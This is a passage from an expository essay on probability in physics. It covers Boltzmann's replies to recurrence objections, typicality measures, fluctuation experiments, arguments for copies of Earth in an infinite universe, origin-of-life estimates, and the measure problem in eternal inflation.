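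Boltzmann accepted the theorem but replied that the second law is statistical rather than absolute, so exceptions are possible but extremely rare. Goldstein, in *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics*, quotes his comparison of Zermelo to a dice player who calculates that a run of 1,000 ones has a probability above 0 and decides that his dice must be loaded because he has never seen such a run. Its probability is about 1 in 10^778.

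Boltzmann also complained that Zermelo hadn't calculated how long a recurrence would take. He estimated that a cubic centimetre of gas would take a number of seconds with many trillions of digits. Goldstein puts the time for 10^20 particles at around 10^(10^20), "in your favorite unit of time". The unit doesn't matter because switching from nanoseconds to billions of years changes the exponent by only about 25.

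Zermelo was right that mechanics and an exceptionless second law can't both be true. But his objection counts against the theory only if we should have seen an exception by now, and a theorem about infinite time can't establish that. In a second reply, in 1897, Boltzmann pointed out that insurance companies rely on probabilities that nobody can rigorously prove apply to a particular case. He couldn't understand how anyone could see a refutation in exceptions that must occur over eons, since probability theory predicts them. He also suggested that our part of the universe might have arisen from such an exception. This idea later led to the puzzle of Boltzmann brains, which are observers that form by chance.

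### How long to wait for half a box

The wait is easier to calculate for a less demanding event, in which all N molecules are in the left half of the box at once, whatever their exact positions and speeds. The chance of this at any moment is 2^(−N), as in Eddington's comparison with the typing monkeys, and Goldstein notes that the left-half states make up the same share of the total volume. Suppose the gas enters ten billion fresh arrangements every second, each with this chance of success.

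| Molecules (N) | Chance per arrangement | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.1 millionths of a second |
| 50 | 1 in 1.1 × 10^15 | about 31 hours |
| 70 | 1 in 1.2 × 10^21 | about 3,700 years |
| 100 | 1 in 1.3 × 10^30 | about 4 × 10^12 years |
| 10^20 | 1 in 10^(3 × 10^19) | about 10^(3 × 10^19) years |

A gas of 100 molecules would take about 290 times the age of the universe to return to its starting state, and a thimbleful of air contains more than 10^19 molecules. Poincaré wrote that "it will suffice to have a little patience" to see heat flow from a cold body to a warm one, in a passage that Sinhababu quotes.

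Ten billion fresh arrangements per second is a generous assumption, because a molecule moving at 500 metres per second travels only 50 nanometres in a ten-billionth of a second. Successive arrangements in an ordinary box are therefore almost the same. Once in the left half, the gas would stay there for many checks in a row, and the gaps between separate visits would be much longer than those in the table.

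The gas's arrangements at different moments aren't independent, but ruling the event out doesn't require them to be. Because the motion preserves volume, the share of starting states that put the gas in the left half at any particular later moment is exactly 2^(−N). The share that put it there at one or more of M chosen moments is therefore at most M × 2^(−N), however the arrangements at those moments depend on each other. If we had checked a gas of 1,000 molecules ten billion times a second since the Big Bang, this bound would be about 4 × 10^(−274). To conclude that a gas that starts elsewhere will reach the left half, however, we need something like ergodicity.

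No real gas stays isolated for nearly this long. Its molecules exchange energy with the walls, and the walls with the room. As Borel recognized, even a small movement of matter as far away as Sirius would soon change the molecules' paths. If we include everything that affects the gas, we get a larger system with a far longer recurrence time, and eventually one whose states may not have a finite volume. The finite calculation depends much less on isolation. Even if the gas exchanges heat with its surroundings, each molecule is still about equally likely to be in either half, so 2^(−N) remains a good estimate of the chance that all N molecules are in a given half at any one moment.

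### From almost all states to this gas

So far we have only compared volumes, but to say whether a gas will fill the box when someone removes a partition, we need a conclusion about one gas in one exact state. The exceptions are also physically possible. Josef Loschmidt, another critic of Boltzmann, pointed out that the laws of mechanics work equally well backwards. If a gas spread from the left half for a minute and we could then reverse the velocity of every molecule, the gas would look ordinary, but a minute later it would all be back in the left half.

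Neither the motion nor the reversal changes volume, so the reversed states have the same volume as the left-half states they came from, a share 2^(−N) of the whole. Goldstein defends the step that most physicists take next. He argues that we have explained a phenomenon if it holds for typical starting states, meaning all except a set that is very small by a natural measure of size. We may then expect the gas in front of us to behave typically. This applies Cournot's principle to exact starting states instead of lottery tickets.

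But the argument needs care when the gas starts in an unusual condition, such as being entirely in the left half. The left-half states make up only 2^(−N) of the volume, so a set of exceptions could be negligible within the whole space and still include every state in which the gas might start. In Goldstein's version, the exceptions must therefore be a tiny share of the states in the gas's *starting condition*. He thinks the motion would have to be "ridiculously special" for this to fail, because the spread-out states are so much more numerous. That is plausible for colliding molecules, but it doesn't follow from the numbers alone, because if molecules never moved, the spread-out states would be just as numerous and the gas would stay in the left half forever.

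Mathematicians have proved some of what is missing. Volchan highlights Oscar Lanford's theorem that, for typical starting states, a very dilute gas of hard spheres follows the Boltzmann equation, under which entropy increases. Lanford's 1975 proof covered only a fraction of the average time between a molecule's collisions, but in 2024 Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma extended the result to much longer times. Both results concern a limit in which the spheres become ever smaller and more numerous.

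### Why measure states by volume?

"Almost all" depends on the choice of measure, as it did for sequences of coin tosses. Someone could invent a measure that gives the reversed states most of the weight, and behavior that obeys the second law would then be atypical. Goldstein requires a measure that people could have agreed on before considering the phenomenon. He also requires that it not change as the system moves, because what counts as typical shouldn't depend on time. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) concludes that this invariance is the only good argument for using volume.

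Invariance alone isn't enough to justify a choice of measure. Werndl (2013), in *Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems*, gives the example of a system that never changes. Every measure is invariant for such a system, including measures that differ completely on which sets are small.

Counting possibilities doesn't give us the right measure either. The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky tried this by counting finite sequences of 0s and 1s equally and extending the measure to infinite sequences. If we read the infinite sequences as binary numbers between 0 and 1, the measure of an interval is its length. Werndl objects that other ways of matching sequences with numbers give other measures, and that length isn't always invariant. For example, the rule that replaces x with 4x(1 − x) sends only the numbers from 0.25 to 0.75 into the interval from 0.75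 to 1, so an interval of length 0.25 comes from one of length 0.5. The measure that mathematicians use for this rule gives both intervals a size of 1/3.

Werndl's own proposal links typicality to the ways people could prepare a system. No experimenter has perfect control over molecules, so we can reasonably assume that shifting a region of phase space very slightly only slightly changes the probability that the gas starts there. This assumption implies that a set of volume 0 has probability 0, however someone prepares the gas. Suppose also that every open region has positive probability under some method of preparation. Werndl then requires that a typicality measure be invariant, and that a set be negligible under it exactly when the set has probability 0 under every preparation of interest. She proves that the standard volume measure meets these requirements, and that any other measure that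 meets them has the same negligible sets.

This is a good defence of ignoring the exceptions in Poincaré's theorem, which have volume exactly 0. It helps less with the second law, whose exceptions have a tiny but positive volume. Hubert (2020), in *Reviving Frequentism*, claims that every measure that gives probability 0 to sets of volume 0 agrees with volume about which behaviour is typical. This can't be quite right for exceptions of positive volume. Always starting with the gas behind a partition is an ordinary way to prepare it, and it gives probability 1 to a set whose share of the volume is 2^(−N).

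If a preparation never makes any region more than C times as probable as its share of the starting volume, a set of exceptions with share s has a probability of at most C × s. When s is 10^(−10^19), the exceptions would be negligible even if C were 10^1,000,000. So we need only assume that nobody can aim at the exceptional states with absurd precision, not that volume gives the exact probabilities. Werndl makes a similar assumption in a second version of her argument, where shifting a region slightly changes its probability by less than some small fixed amount.

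### Why expect what is typical?

Even with the right measure, one can ask why a small volume should explain anything. Goldstein sees no problem here as a scientist. As a philosopher, he grants that the question is hard but compares it to Hume's problem of why we should expect the future to resemble the past. The comparison seems fair, since one can ask the same question about any rule for acting on small probabilities.

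His suggestion that typicality is a simpler notion than probability is less convincing. He holds that the measure serves only to identify negligible sets, so it needn't add up in the usual way, and that a set of size 1/2 doesn't really differ from one of size 3/4. But we need addition to know that many small sets of exceptions are still small when combined, and the proof of Poincaré's theorem relies on it. Hubert goes further and tries to define probability through typicality, as the long-run frequency that almost all starting states of a physical system produce. This improves on older frequentism, because the laws of physics settle what would happen in further tosses, but it still requires a reason to expect the actual starting state to be typical. *Can Bohmian mechanics be considered complete?* (2025), which discusses similar arguments about a deterministic version of quantum mechanics,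 argues that the new word is unnecessary and causes confusion.

*Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality* (2026) raises a more precise difficulty. Measures give the sizes of sets, but we want to call a *particular* state typical. If we define a typical state as one that lies outside every set of measure 0, no state is typical, because each state is the only member of some set of measure 0.

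The paper solves this by considering only the sets of exceptions that a computer program could specify. In each test, a program describes a sequence of regions whose measures shrink towards 0 at a known rate, and a state fails if it lies in all of them. A state that passes every test is called Martin-Löf random, after the Swedish mathematician Per Martin-Löf. There are only as many programs as whole numbers, so by countable additivity the set of states that fail at least one test has measure 0. A law of nature could then require the actual starting state to be random in this sense.

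A law requiring the starting state to be Martin-Löf random makes a definite claim about one world, unlike the statement that the starting state is typical. But the law excludes only a set of measure 0. Loschmidt's reversed states have positive measure, and almost all of them are Martin-Löf random, so the law would allow a gas to gather in the left half of its container today. To expect that it won't, we still have to disregard a set whose measure is very small but not 0.

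The arguments are weaker when physicists apply them to the whole universe. Entropy has been rising since the Big Bang, so it must have started very low. Goldstein cites Roger Penrose's estimate that suitable starting states make up about 1 part in 10^(10^123) of the total volume of possible states. If a small volume were always a reason not to expect something, we shouldn't expect a universe like ours. The usual reply is to assume the low-entropy start as an extra law and apply the measure only to the states compatible with it. *An account of the arrow of time when scale is surplus* (2025) takes seriously the complaints that no one has a good explanation of that start and that it is unclear how to measure the states of a universe once gravity matters. Goldstein is more hopeful because gravity makes matter clump, so matter spread evenly through space has very low entropy where gravity dominates.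 An even spread is also arguably the most natural starting state.

None of this casts much doubt on the prediction about the gas in the box. The gas's states have a finite volume, we know how it came to be in the left half, and anyone who doubts the prediction can put the partition back and repeat the experiment.

### A bead in a laser trap

Repeating the experiment with a litre of air will never reveal an exception, so testing whether 2^(−N) is the right chance takes a smaller system. Baldovin, Gradenigo and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* that the laws of heat are simple because measuring a quantity such as pressure averages over a huge number of molecules. When few molecules contribute, the exceptions no longer average out.

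In 2002, G. M. Wang, Edith Sevick and colleagues in Australia reported an experiment with a latex bead about 6 micrometres across in water. A focused laser beam trapped the bead, holding it like a weak spring, and the researchers moved the trap slowly through the water. Usually the bead lagged behind the centre of the trap, and friction turned the work of pulling it into heat, which raised the entropy. But water molecules struck the bead at random and sometimes pushed it ahead of the centre. The bead then pulled the trap forwards, using heat from the water, and the entropy fell.

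The researchers repeated this hundreds of times and added up the entropy change over each run. Many short runs ended with a net decrease, and some decreases lasted up to about two seconds. The decreases disappeared over longer times, and the entropy rose on average, so nobody could run an engine this way.

The results agreed with the fluctuation theorem, a formula that physicists had derived in the 1990s. Under this theorem, an entropy decrease of size A is e^(−A) times as probable as an increase of the same size, where A is measured in units of Boltzmann's constant. A decrease of 1 unit is about 37% as probable as an increase of 1 unit, so it is easy to observe. The ratio is about 1 in 22,000 for 10 units and about 4 × 10^(−44) for 100 units.

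The bead's brief decreases in entropy show that the exceptions Boltzmann predicted are real, although they are not a Poincaré recurrence, since the bead did not return to its exact starting state. They also show that these exceptions become rarer at the rate implied by Boltzmann's way of counting states. Squeezing a gas into half its volume lowers its entropy by about 0.693 units per molecule, or 69.3 units for 100 molecules. The corresponding chance, e^(−69.3), is 2^(−100), the same chance used to calculate the wait of four trillion years.

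## Copies of the Earth in an infinite universe

A gas would take far too long to return to its starting state because its random trials happen one after another. If space is infinite, infinitely many regions like ours could develop at the same time, so a rare outcome would not require a long wait. Several physicists have concluded that exact copies of the Earth and its people exist extremely far away. Vaas (2006), in *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future*, calls this a kind of "spatial eternal recurrence".

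The argument has six steps.

1. Space is infinite, and matter fills it about as evenly elsewhere as it does here.
2. A region of a given size can have only finitely many distinguishable histories up to now.
3. Our region's history has a chance above 0, and the same chance in every other region of that size.
4. Regions that are far enough apart develop independently.
5. So, with probability 1, infinitely many regions have the same history as ours.
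6. So copies of the Earth exist.

Step 5 follows from steps 1, 3 and 4 by the second Borel–Cantelli lemma. Step 2 isn't one of the lemma's premises, but it helps support step 3.

Vaas compares such a universe to a lattice filled at random with zeros and ones, in which every finite pattern occurs infinitely often. In a three-dimensional lattice, a 4 × 4 × 4 block has 2^64 possible patterns, or about 1.8 × 10^19, so we would have to search roughly that many blocks to find a second copy of a particular pattern. The number of blocks within a given distance grows with the cube of the distance, so the nearest copy would typically be a few million blocks away.

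### From similar regions to identical ones

The cosmologist George Ellis and G. B. Brundrit published the first modern version of the argument for copies of the Earth in 1979. *About the Infinite Repetition of Histories in Space* (Soler Gil and Alfonseca, 2013) sets out its steps. Ellis and Brundrit assumed an infinite, homogeneous universe and a nonzero chance of life. DNA molecules can't be arbitrarily long, so there are only finitely many kinds of DNA-based creature, and each should occur infinitely often. They found it "difficult to provide an argument why a particular history should occur only once". But they used classical physics, in which positions and speeds vary continuously, so they could argue only for histories very similar to ours.

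In *Many worlds in one* (2001), Garriga and Vilenkin derived the infinity of space from a theory of the early universe instead of assuming it, and used quantum mechanics to argue that the number of histories is finite. From this they concluded that some regions have histories identical to ours. They called their argument "far from being a rigorous proof" but thought it made the conclusion rather plausible.

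In *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin include the words "with probability 1". They acknowledge that an infinite universe could contain only finitely many regions with a given history, but they set this possibility aside because its probability is "strictly zero". This is an application of Cournot's principle, and the conditions for it are favourable because all the trials take place if space is infinite and full of matter, whereas a machine that draws numbers may break down before it draws a 7. The inference from step 5 to step 6 is therefore about as safe as such an inference can be, and the doubts mostly concern the first four steps.

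The best-known version is by the physicist Max Tegmark. Tegmark (2003), in *Parallel Universes*, estimated how far away the copies are:

- about 10^(10^29) metres to the nearest identical copy of you
- about 10^(10^91) metres to a sphere 100 light-years in radius that is identical to the one around us, so that its inhabitants will have the same experiences as us for the next century
- about 10^(10^115) metres to a copy of the whole region we can observe.

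The observable region itself has a radius of about 4 × 10^26 metres.

### Flat space can be finite

The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees in flat space, more in closed (positively curved) space, and less in open (negatively curved) space. Cosmologists describe the curvature with a number, Ω_K, which is 0 for flat space, negative for closed space and positive for open space. In the simplest models, closed space is finite, and flat and open space are infinite. Tegmark therefore listed measurements showing that space is nearly flat as evidence that it is infinite.

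Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues (2026), in *The Topology of the Universe*, call this kind of inference a "long-standing misconception". A space can be like a room in which anyone who walks out through a wall comes back in through the opposite wall, and anyone who climbs through the ceiling comes up through the floor. The angles of every triangle in the room add up to 180 degrees, so the space is flat, but its volume is finite. Flat space can have 18 overall shapes, or topologies. According to *On the subtleties of statistical isotropy in cosmic topology* (2026), eight of them have infinite volume, which leaves ten that are finite. Open space can also have a finite volume.

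Recent measurements of the curvature of space are close to flat but lean slightly towards open. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) combines a large map of galaxies and quasars with the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the hot early universe, and gives Ω_K = 0.0021 ± 0.0011. *SPT-3G D1* (2026), which uses the bending of that radiation by matter, gives a value 1.0 standard deviations from flat, or 1.9 when combined with the DESI map. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (Turner, Dhawan and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the background radiation and combines DESI data with supernovae, which are exploding stars. Three collections of supernovae give Ω_K values of 0.22, 0.33 and 0.26, with uncertainties of roughly 0.1 to 0.15. Flat space is about two standard deviations from these values, but the preference for open space weakens without the nearer supernovae. Earlier data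 from the Planck satellite had hinted at closed space.

More precise measurements of curvature won't settle whether the universe is infinite. *Cosmology and Science Education* (2012) points out that every measurement has a margin of error, so nobody can establish that the curvature is exactly 0. Even an exactly flat universe could be finite, with any of ten topologies.

Astronomers can look directly for a finite topology. If space wraps around on a small enough scale, light from the same place reaches us from two directions, and the microwave background should contain pairs of matching circles. Searches have found none. Copi and colleagues report that the shortest route around the universe through our location must therefore be at least 98.5% of the diameter of the sphere from which the background radiation comes. They think future data could extend the search to about 1.2 times that diameter.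 If the shortest route is much longer than that, they know of no way to detect the topology.

Evidence can therefore show that space is finite, but not that it is infinite. In *Multiverses and Cosmology*, Stoeger, Ellis and Kirchner describe two discoveries that would count against infinite space. Astronomers might find that we have already seen all the way around the universe, or prove that space is closed.

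### Infinite space from endless inflation

Garriga and Vilenkin use the theory of inflation rather than curvature measurements. According to this theory, the early universe briefly expanded extremely fast. The theory explains why space looks so flat and even, and why it contains the slight irregularities that grew into galaxies.

An unstable high-energy state drives inflation, and it decays at random, sooner in some places than in others. In most models, the parts that haven't decayed expand faster than they decay, so inflation always continues somewhere. Where it has ended, it leaves an "island universe" like ours, and Garriga and Vilenkin argue that each island is infinite.

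Knobe and colleagues add that the universe containing all these infinite islands may itself be finite. This is possible because there is more than one way to label times. If we use a single time for the whole universe, our island may have a finite volume at any given time, but it keeps growing at its edges as more of the surrounding space stops inflating. If we instead measure time at each place from when inflation ended there, the places that share our present age include those at the edges, however late they formed. Since the growth never stops, there are infinitely many such places.

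Relativity doesn't single out one of these labellings as correct. Under the first, only finitely many regions have formed so far, although more will always follow, while under the second, infinitely many have reached our age now. Either way, the infinity of space depends on inflation never ending, so this argument for step 1 is no more certain than that claim.

The evidence for inflation in our own past is much stronger than the evidence for endless inflation. Stoeger and colleagues object that models of endless inflation extend known physics far beyond the conditions where anyone has tested it, and that the energy fields they use have no established connection with known particles.

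### Counting histories

In step 2, a history is a record of what each small cell of space contains at each moment, to within some margin. If there were only 3 cells in space and time, and each could have any of 10 distinguishable contents, there would be 10^3 = 1,000 possible histories.

In classical physics, the cells and margins can be as small as we like, so the number of histories is infinite. But in quantum mechanics, histories that are too similar interfere with each other, so we can't assign them separate probabilities. Garriga and Vilenkin therefore argue that there is a finest useful description. They count at most about 10^244 cells in our observable region since the microwave background formed, which gives at most about e^(10^244) histories. With cells the size of atoms, which they consider more realistic, the exponent falls below 10^150.

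Soler Gil and Alfonseca raise several objections to this count. Nobody has shown that space comes in discrete units, and physicists disagree about the interpretation of quantum mechanics that Garriga and Vilenkin use. Gravity also allows matter to reach unlimited densities, which would require infinitely many categories. Garriga and Vilenkin put all densities above a certain limit into one category, on the grounds that such densities are far from human experience. Soler Gil and Alfonseca reply that every region passed through extreme densities in the Big Bang, and that the Earth travels around a galaxy with a black hole at its centre. They add that the number of distinguishable states may keep growing as the universe expands.

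These objections don't seem fatal. Garriga and Vilenkin start their histories when the background radiation formed, about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, when densities were ordinary. Only a finite time has passed since then, so expansion can't have made the number of cells infinite. Two regions that differ only inside a black hole could still contain identical Earths.

If copies only need to be alike enough that nobody could tell them apart, the argument doesn't need quantum mechanics. We can choose how closely they must match, for example by recording every atom's position to a billionth of a metre and its speed to a similar precision. A region of limited size and energy has only finitely many possible records. Garriga and Vilenkin make a similar argument about minds. If thinking consists of separate steps, like the firing of nerve cells, then the minds in a finite region can go through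 only finitely many sequences of steps in a finite time.

### Why ours should repeat

If there are infinitely many regions but only finitely many possible histories, at least one history must occur infinitely often. This follows without any theory of probability. But it doesn't follow that *our* history occurs again. If there are ten possible histories and ours is number 7, every other region could have number 3.

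Any histories that occur only finitely often take up only finitely many regions in total, so all but finitely many regions have histories that occur infinitely often. This doesn't show that our region is almost certainly one of them. That conclusion would treat our region as a random pick from infinitely many, each equally likely, and countable additivity rules out such a distribution.

Step 3 is supposed to close the gap by giving our history a positive chance in every region. In a 2014 book quoted by Sangalli, Tegmark argued that the probability of your life "clearly isn't zero, since it in fact happened right here". As stated, the argument is mistaken, because events of probability 0 can happen, as endless coin tosses show. Soler Gil and Alfonseca note that Ellis and Brundrit avoided this error. They recognized that our existence doesn't prove that life had a positive chance, and also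 assumed that small changes in conditions wouldn't reduce that chance to 0.

Knobe and colleagues get the positive chance from quantum mechanics, in which anything the conservation laws allow has a probability above 0. Another argument requires only that the number of possible histories be finite. Suppose there are N, so their average chance is 1/N. At most N histories have a chance below a millionth of that average, so the chances of all such histories add up to less than one in a million. By Cournot's principle, we may expect a particular region not to have such a history, and we can apply this to our own region because we specified the event without looking at what happened here. So the chance of our history is probably at least one millionth of 1/N, which is tiny but positive.

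Step 2 matters here because if the number of histories were infinite, they could all have probability 0, and we could learn nothing about our history's chance from the fact that it happened.

Soler Gil and Alfonseca also argue that the chance of even a nearly identical history is 0 in the classical version. They represent each history as a curve in a space of all possible configurations. The curves close to ours fill a finite volume and the whole space has an infinite volume, so they divide a finite number by infinity and get 0. But this assumes that probability is spread evenly over an infinite space, which countable additivity doesn't allow. Under a normal distribution, for example, every stretch of an infinitely long line has a positive probability.

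Their second argument is that matter moves chaotically, so two histories that differ slightly at the start will drift far apart. Chaos makes near-copies much rarer, but not impossible. Over a finite time, it magnifies a small difference by a finite factor, so regions that start out similar enough will still be similar today.

### Are distant regions random trials?

Nearby regions may not be independent. Garriga and Vilenkin expect neighbouring regions to resemble each other slightly, so they suggest using only regions that are far apart, of which there are still infinitely many. Tegmark gives technical conditions under which this works, including that the resemblance between regions falls to zero as the distance between them grows.

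The chances needn't be equal. The number of regions at a distance of about r grows in proportion to r², so the sum of the chances is infinite even if the chance per region falls as 1/r³. If it falls as 1/r⁴, the sum is finite, and by the first Borel–Cantelli lemma there are almost surely only finitely many copies. The chance might fall that quickly if matter thinned out far beyond the region we can see.

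Tegmark replies that matter is spread more evenly on larger scales. The masses in spheres of the same size typically differ by about 100% at a radius of 3 × 10^23 metres, by 1% at 10^25 metres, and by about 0.001% near the limit of what we can observe. These measurements are good evidence against models in which our surroundings are an island in empty space. But they all come from one region, so a model in which matter thins out far beyond our horizon fits them equally well. Soler Gil and Alfonseca therefore recommend taking no position on what lies that far away.

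Sangalli's main criticism is that "random" means different things in the theorem and in nature. In the theorem, it means only that the outcomes have numbers called probabilities attached to them. In nature, it describes a physical process that we don't fully understand and don't know how to manufacture. A theorem about trials that are random in the first sense can't guarantee that a physical process produces a particular result.

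The pseudorandom generator described earlier shows why this matters. It passes statistical tests but never produces most long texts. If a similar rule with limited memory had set the starting conditions of every region, everything we can observe might look random, yet our history might never occur again.

Tegmark wrote that the early irregularities in our region are consistent with a Gaussian random field, a pattern in which the values at any set of points jointly follow bell curves. Sangalli asks what evidence shows that such irregularities would produce every possible universe. We can't determine from the data whether the bell curve continues indefinitely. A fluctuation of more than ten standard deviations has a probability of about 10^(−23), so a field in which such fluctuations never occurred would look the same to us. Sangalli's question therefore counts more strongly against Tegmark's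 claim that everything physically possible happens somewhere than against his claim that copies of the Earth exist, because copies require only the ordinary fluctuations that our region contains, in the same arrangement.

Sangalli also compares Tegmark's certainty with a Borges story in which immortals believe that, in infinite time, somebody is bound to compose the *Odyssey*. He accepts that the copies may exist, but considers Tegmark's claims "little more than a gamble". The drawing machine showed that his general rule, that a probabilistic argument can't establish existence, is too strong. But people can inspect such a machine, and nobody has inspected the process that sets the conditions in distant regions. We have only a single sample of its results, the region we live in.

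### A finite universe that is large enough

Copies of the Earth don't require infinite space. If a finite universe has M regions like ours, and each has a chance p of matching ours, the finite formula implies that a copy is almost certain when M × p is well above 1.

We can get a value for p from Tegmark's estimate that about 10^115 protons could fit into the observable region at temperatures up to 10^8 degrees. Each proton's place can be full or empty, so there are N = 2^(10^115) possible arrangements. If they are all equally likely, p = 1/N. We then need about N regions to expect one copy, and the distance to it is about the cube root of N times our region's radius.

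This works out at about 10^(10^114), not 10^(10^115). Tegmark was rounding very roughly, but the two distances differ by a factor with about 9 × 10^114 digits. Switching from metres to light-years changes the exponent by only 16.

| Number of regions like ours (M) | Expected copies of our region (Mp) | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10^(−3 × 10^114) | practically 0 |
| 10^100 | 10^(−3 × 10^114) | practically 0 |
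| N | 1 | 0.632 |
| 5N | 5 | 0.993 |

The first row describes a closed universe with Ω_K = −0.001, roughly the smallest curvature that current measurements can distinguish from 0. The second shows that even a vastly larger universe wouldn't noticeably improve the chance of a copy, just as adding typists hardly improves the chance of *Hamlet*. But once the universe is large enough that a copy is likely, widening it by a factor of 1.7 makes a copy nearly certain.

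To contain N regions, a closed universe would need a curvature of about 10^(−2 × 10^114), which is too small for any measurement to distinguish from 0. So if space is nearly flat, we can't find out by measuring whether it is infinite, finite but large enough for copies, or finite and far too small.

Tegmark calls his estimate extremely conservative because the processes that form planets and people operate everywhere and make copies of a person much more likely than random shuffling would. This seems right for people. The threshold for a copy of one person, 10^(10^29) metres, is far lower than the threshold for a copy of our whole region, but it is still far beyond anything we could establish by measurement.

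### Believing in what nobody can observe

Knobe and colleagues have a good reply to the objection that nobody will ever see the copies. If a theory does well when tested on what scientists can observe, they have reason to believe what it implies about things they can't. Physicists are confident, for example, that nuclear fusion takes place at the centre of the Sun, though nobody has been there. Tegmark compares distant regions to ships beyond the horizon, which we believe in because we could see them if we moved or waited.

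How strong this reply is depends on whether the tests bear on the part of the theory that has the surprising consequence. If there were no fusion in the Sun, we would detect fewer neutrinos, and the Sun would be hard to explain. But if space were finite and 10^1,000 times as wide as the observable region, every observation so far would be the same as if it were infinite, and our region would almost certainly have no copy. The success of the standard model of cosmology is therefore good evidence for many regions beyond our horizon, but much weaker evidence for infinitely many, or for 10^(10^114).

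A theory that predicts both the irregularities we see and an inflation that never ends is better supported, because evidence of the irregularities is also some evidence of endless inflation. This evidence is weaker the more rival theories explain the same irregularities with an inflation that stops. A person's credence in the copies can then be substantial, but it should stay close to their credence in the theory, no matter how close to 1 the probability of copies is under that theory.

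Stoeger and colleagues object more fundamentally to infinite space. They describe the existence of an actual infinity as "certainly not observationally provable" and call it an untestable proposal. Ellis, one of the three, had helped to introduce the argument for copies. In this later work, he and his co-authors cite such copies as one of the deeply paradoxical consequences of an infinite universe.

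They also argue that an actual infinity can't exist, because anything physically real must be definite and complete, whereas an infinite collection is by definition unbounded and indeterminate. They add that an infinite collection could never come about, since a process that adds one thing at a time would never finish, and a process that produced everything at once would need infinite energy. *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology*, following the mathematician David Hilbert, similarly describes infinity as a quantity "that can never be attained".

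This argument is weaker than the complaint about testing. An endless row of numbered boxes has no last box, but the contents of each box can be definite, so "unbounded" doesn't imply "indeterminate". And if space was infinite from the start, it never had to become infinite by adding parts. As for testing, no observation could confirm that space is infinite, and physicists can hope at most for a well-tested theory that implies it.

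### Life as a very rare accident

Some scientists have used the same reasoning to explain how life began. Natural selection can build complicated organisms only once something can copy itself, and it is unclear how the first self-copying thing arose.

In 2007 the biologist Eugene Koonin applied Garriga and Vilenkin's argument to this problem. He considered a system that could both copy RNA (a chain molecule related to DNA) and use it to build proteins. He assumed that about 1,800 RNA units would have to fall into the right order by chance, and estimated the probability of this happening anywhere in the observable region at less than 10^(−1018). He argued that even such an event is inevitable in an infinite universe with a finite number of histories, and that we would naturally find ourselves in one of the rare places where it happened.

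Koonin's version needs far less space than a copy of the Earth. If the chance of success in each region equalled his upper limit, we would expect one success in about 10^1018 regions. A universe with that many regions would be about 10^339 times as wide as the part we can observe, which is tiny compared with Tegmark's distances.

The astronomer Tomonori Totani made a more modest argument in 2020 that doesn't need infinite space. An RNA molecule probably has to be at least 40 to 100 units long to copy itself. Totani calculated that random chemistry on an Earth-like planet would probably produce such a molecule only if about 20 units were enough. The observable universe contains about 10^22 stars, too few to make up the difference, but he estimated that inflation created more than 10^100 Sun-like stars in all. If life begins around only one star in 10^99, the expected number of origins among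 10^100 stars is 10, and the probability of none is about 0.00005. The expected number among the 10^22 stars we can observe is only 10^(−77).

Monton (2004), in *Life is Evidence for an Infinite Universe*, reverses the argument. Life seems improbable in a small universe and likely in an infinite one, so its existence is evidence that space is infinite. This works if the evidence is that life exists *somewhere*, but not obviously if the evidence is that life exists *on this planet*, because extra planets elsewhere don't improve the chances here. Similarly, millions of other players make it more likely that somebody will win a lottery twice, but they don't improve any particular player's chances.

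Appealing to endless trials can also make a bad explanation look acceptable. If life has a 10^(−1018) chance of arising in each region of an infinite universe, it will arise somewhere with probability 1. The same is true if the chance is 10^(−1,000,000), and a whole elephant would also suddenly assemble somewhere with probability 1. So showing that life would almost surely arise somewhere gives us no reason to prefer one account of its origin to another.

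Other evidence can distinguish them. Totani pointed out that discovering life with a separate origin from ours would imply that some unknown process forms long RNA molecules much faster than random chemistry does. In the example above, the chance of finding even one such origin in the observable universe would be at most about 10^(−77). Microbes on Mars could therefore refute the hypothesis of a very rare accident, provided life hadn't travelled between the two planets. Failing to find life elsewhere would support the hypothesis only weakly, because life would also be hard to find if it began around one star in a billion.

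Laboratory work could also count against the hypothesis. Koonin's figure assumes that 1,800 units had to come together without selection. If chemists found a short molecule that copies itself under natural conditions, selection could have started with that molecule and improved it in small steps. Koonin's calculation would then no longer apply.

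## Counting observers when everything happens infinitely often

Suppose the argument for copies of the Earth is right, and infinitely many regions of space resemble ours. Then infinitely many people are about to toss a fair coin a hundred times. Infinitely many of them will get close to fifty heads, but infinitely many will also get a hundred. In a large finite population, a hundred heads would be rare in the sense that about one person in 10^30 would get it. Here both groups are infinite, so "rare" needs another meaning.

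Counting doesn't supply one, because the share of each group depends on the order of counting, as it did for rearranged coin tosses. Guth and Vanchurin's *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox* (2011) illustrates this with the whole numbers. In the usual order, the share of even numbers approaches 1/2. If two odd numbers come before each even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, …), it approaches 1/3. With 999 odd numbers before each even one, it approaches 1/1000.

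This is a less serious problem for the coin tosses themselves. To move the share of heads away from 1/2, we would have to sort the tosses by how they landed. If we fix the order without regard to the results, the strong law still applies. It may not apply when what happens in a region affects its place in the count.

### Where to stop counting

In endless inflation, new island universes keep forming and every possible event happens infinitely often, so a theory needs a further rule to distinguish common events from rare ones. Physicists call such a rule a measure, and the difficulty of choosing one the **measure problem**.

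Many proposed rules use a cut-off time. We start with a finite patch of space and follow the region that grows from it. We count the events of two kinds that happen in that region before the cut-off, take the ratio of the counts, and let the cut-off time increase without end. The ratio should approach a limit, but the limit depends on which clock we use to label times across the universe.

The clock matters because the number of island universes grows exponentially. If the number doubled every minute, about half of those counted at any cut-off would have formed in the minute before it.

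One natural choice is proper time, which is the time shown by a clock that moves along with the expanding space. On this clock, the counted region may grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 10^−38 seconds. Compare island universes of our age with similar ones that are one second younger. The younger ones formed after an extra second of growth, so they outnumber the others by a factor of about

e^(1/10^−38) = e^(10^38).

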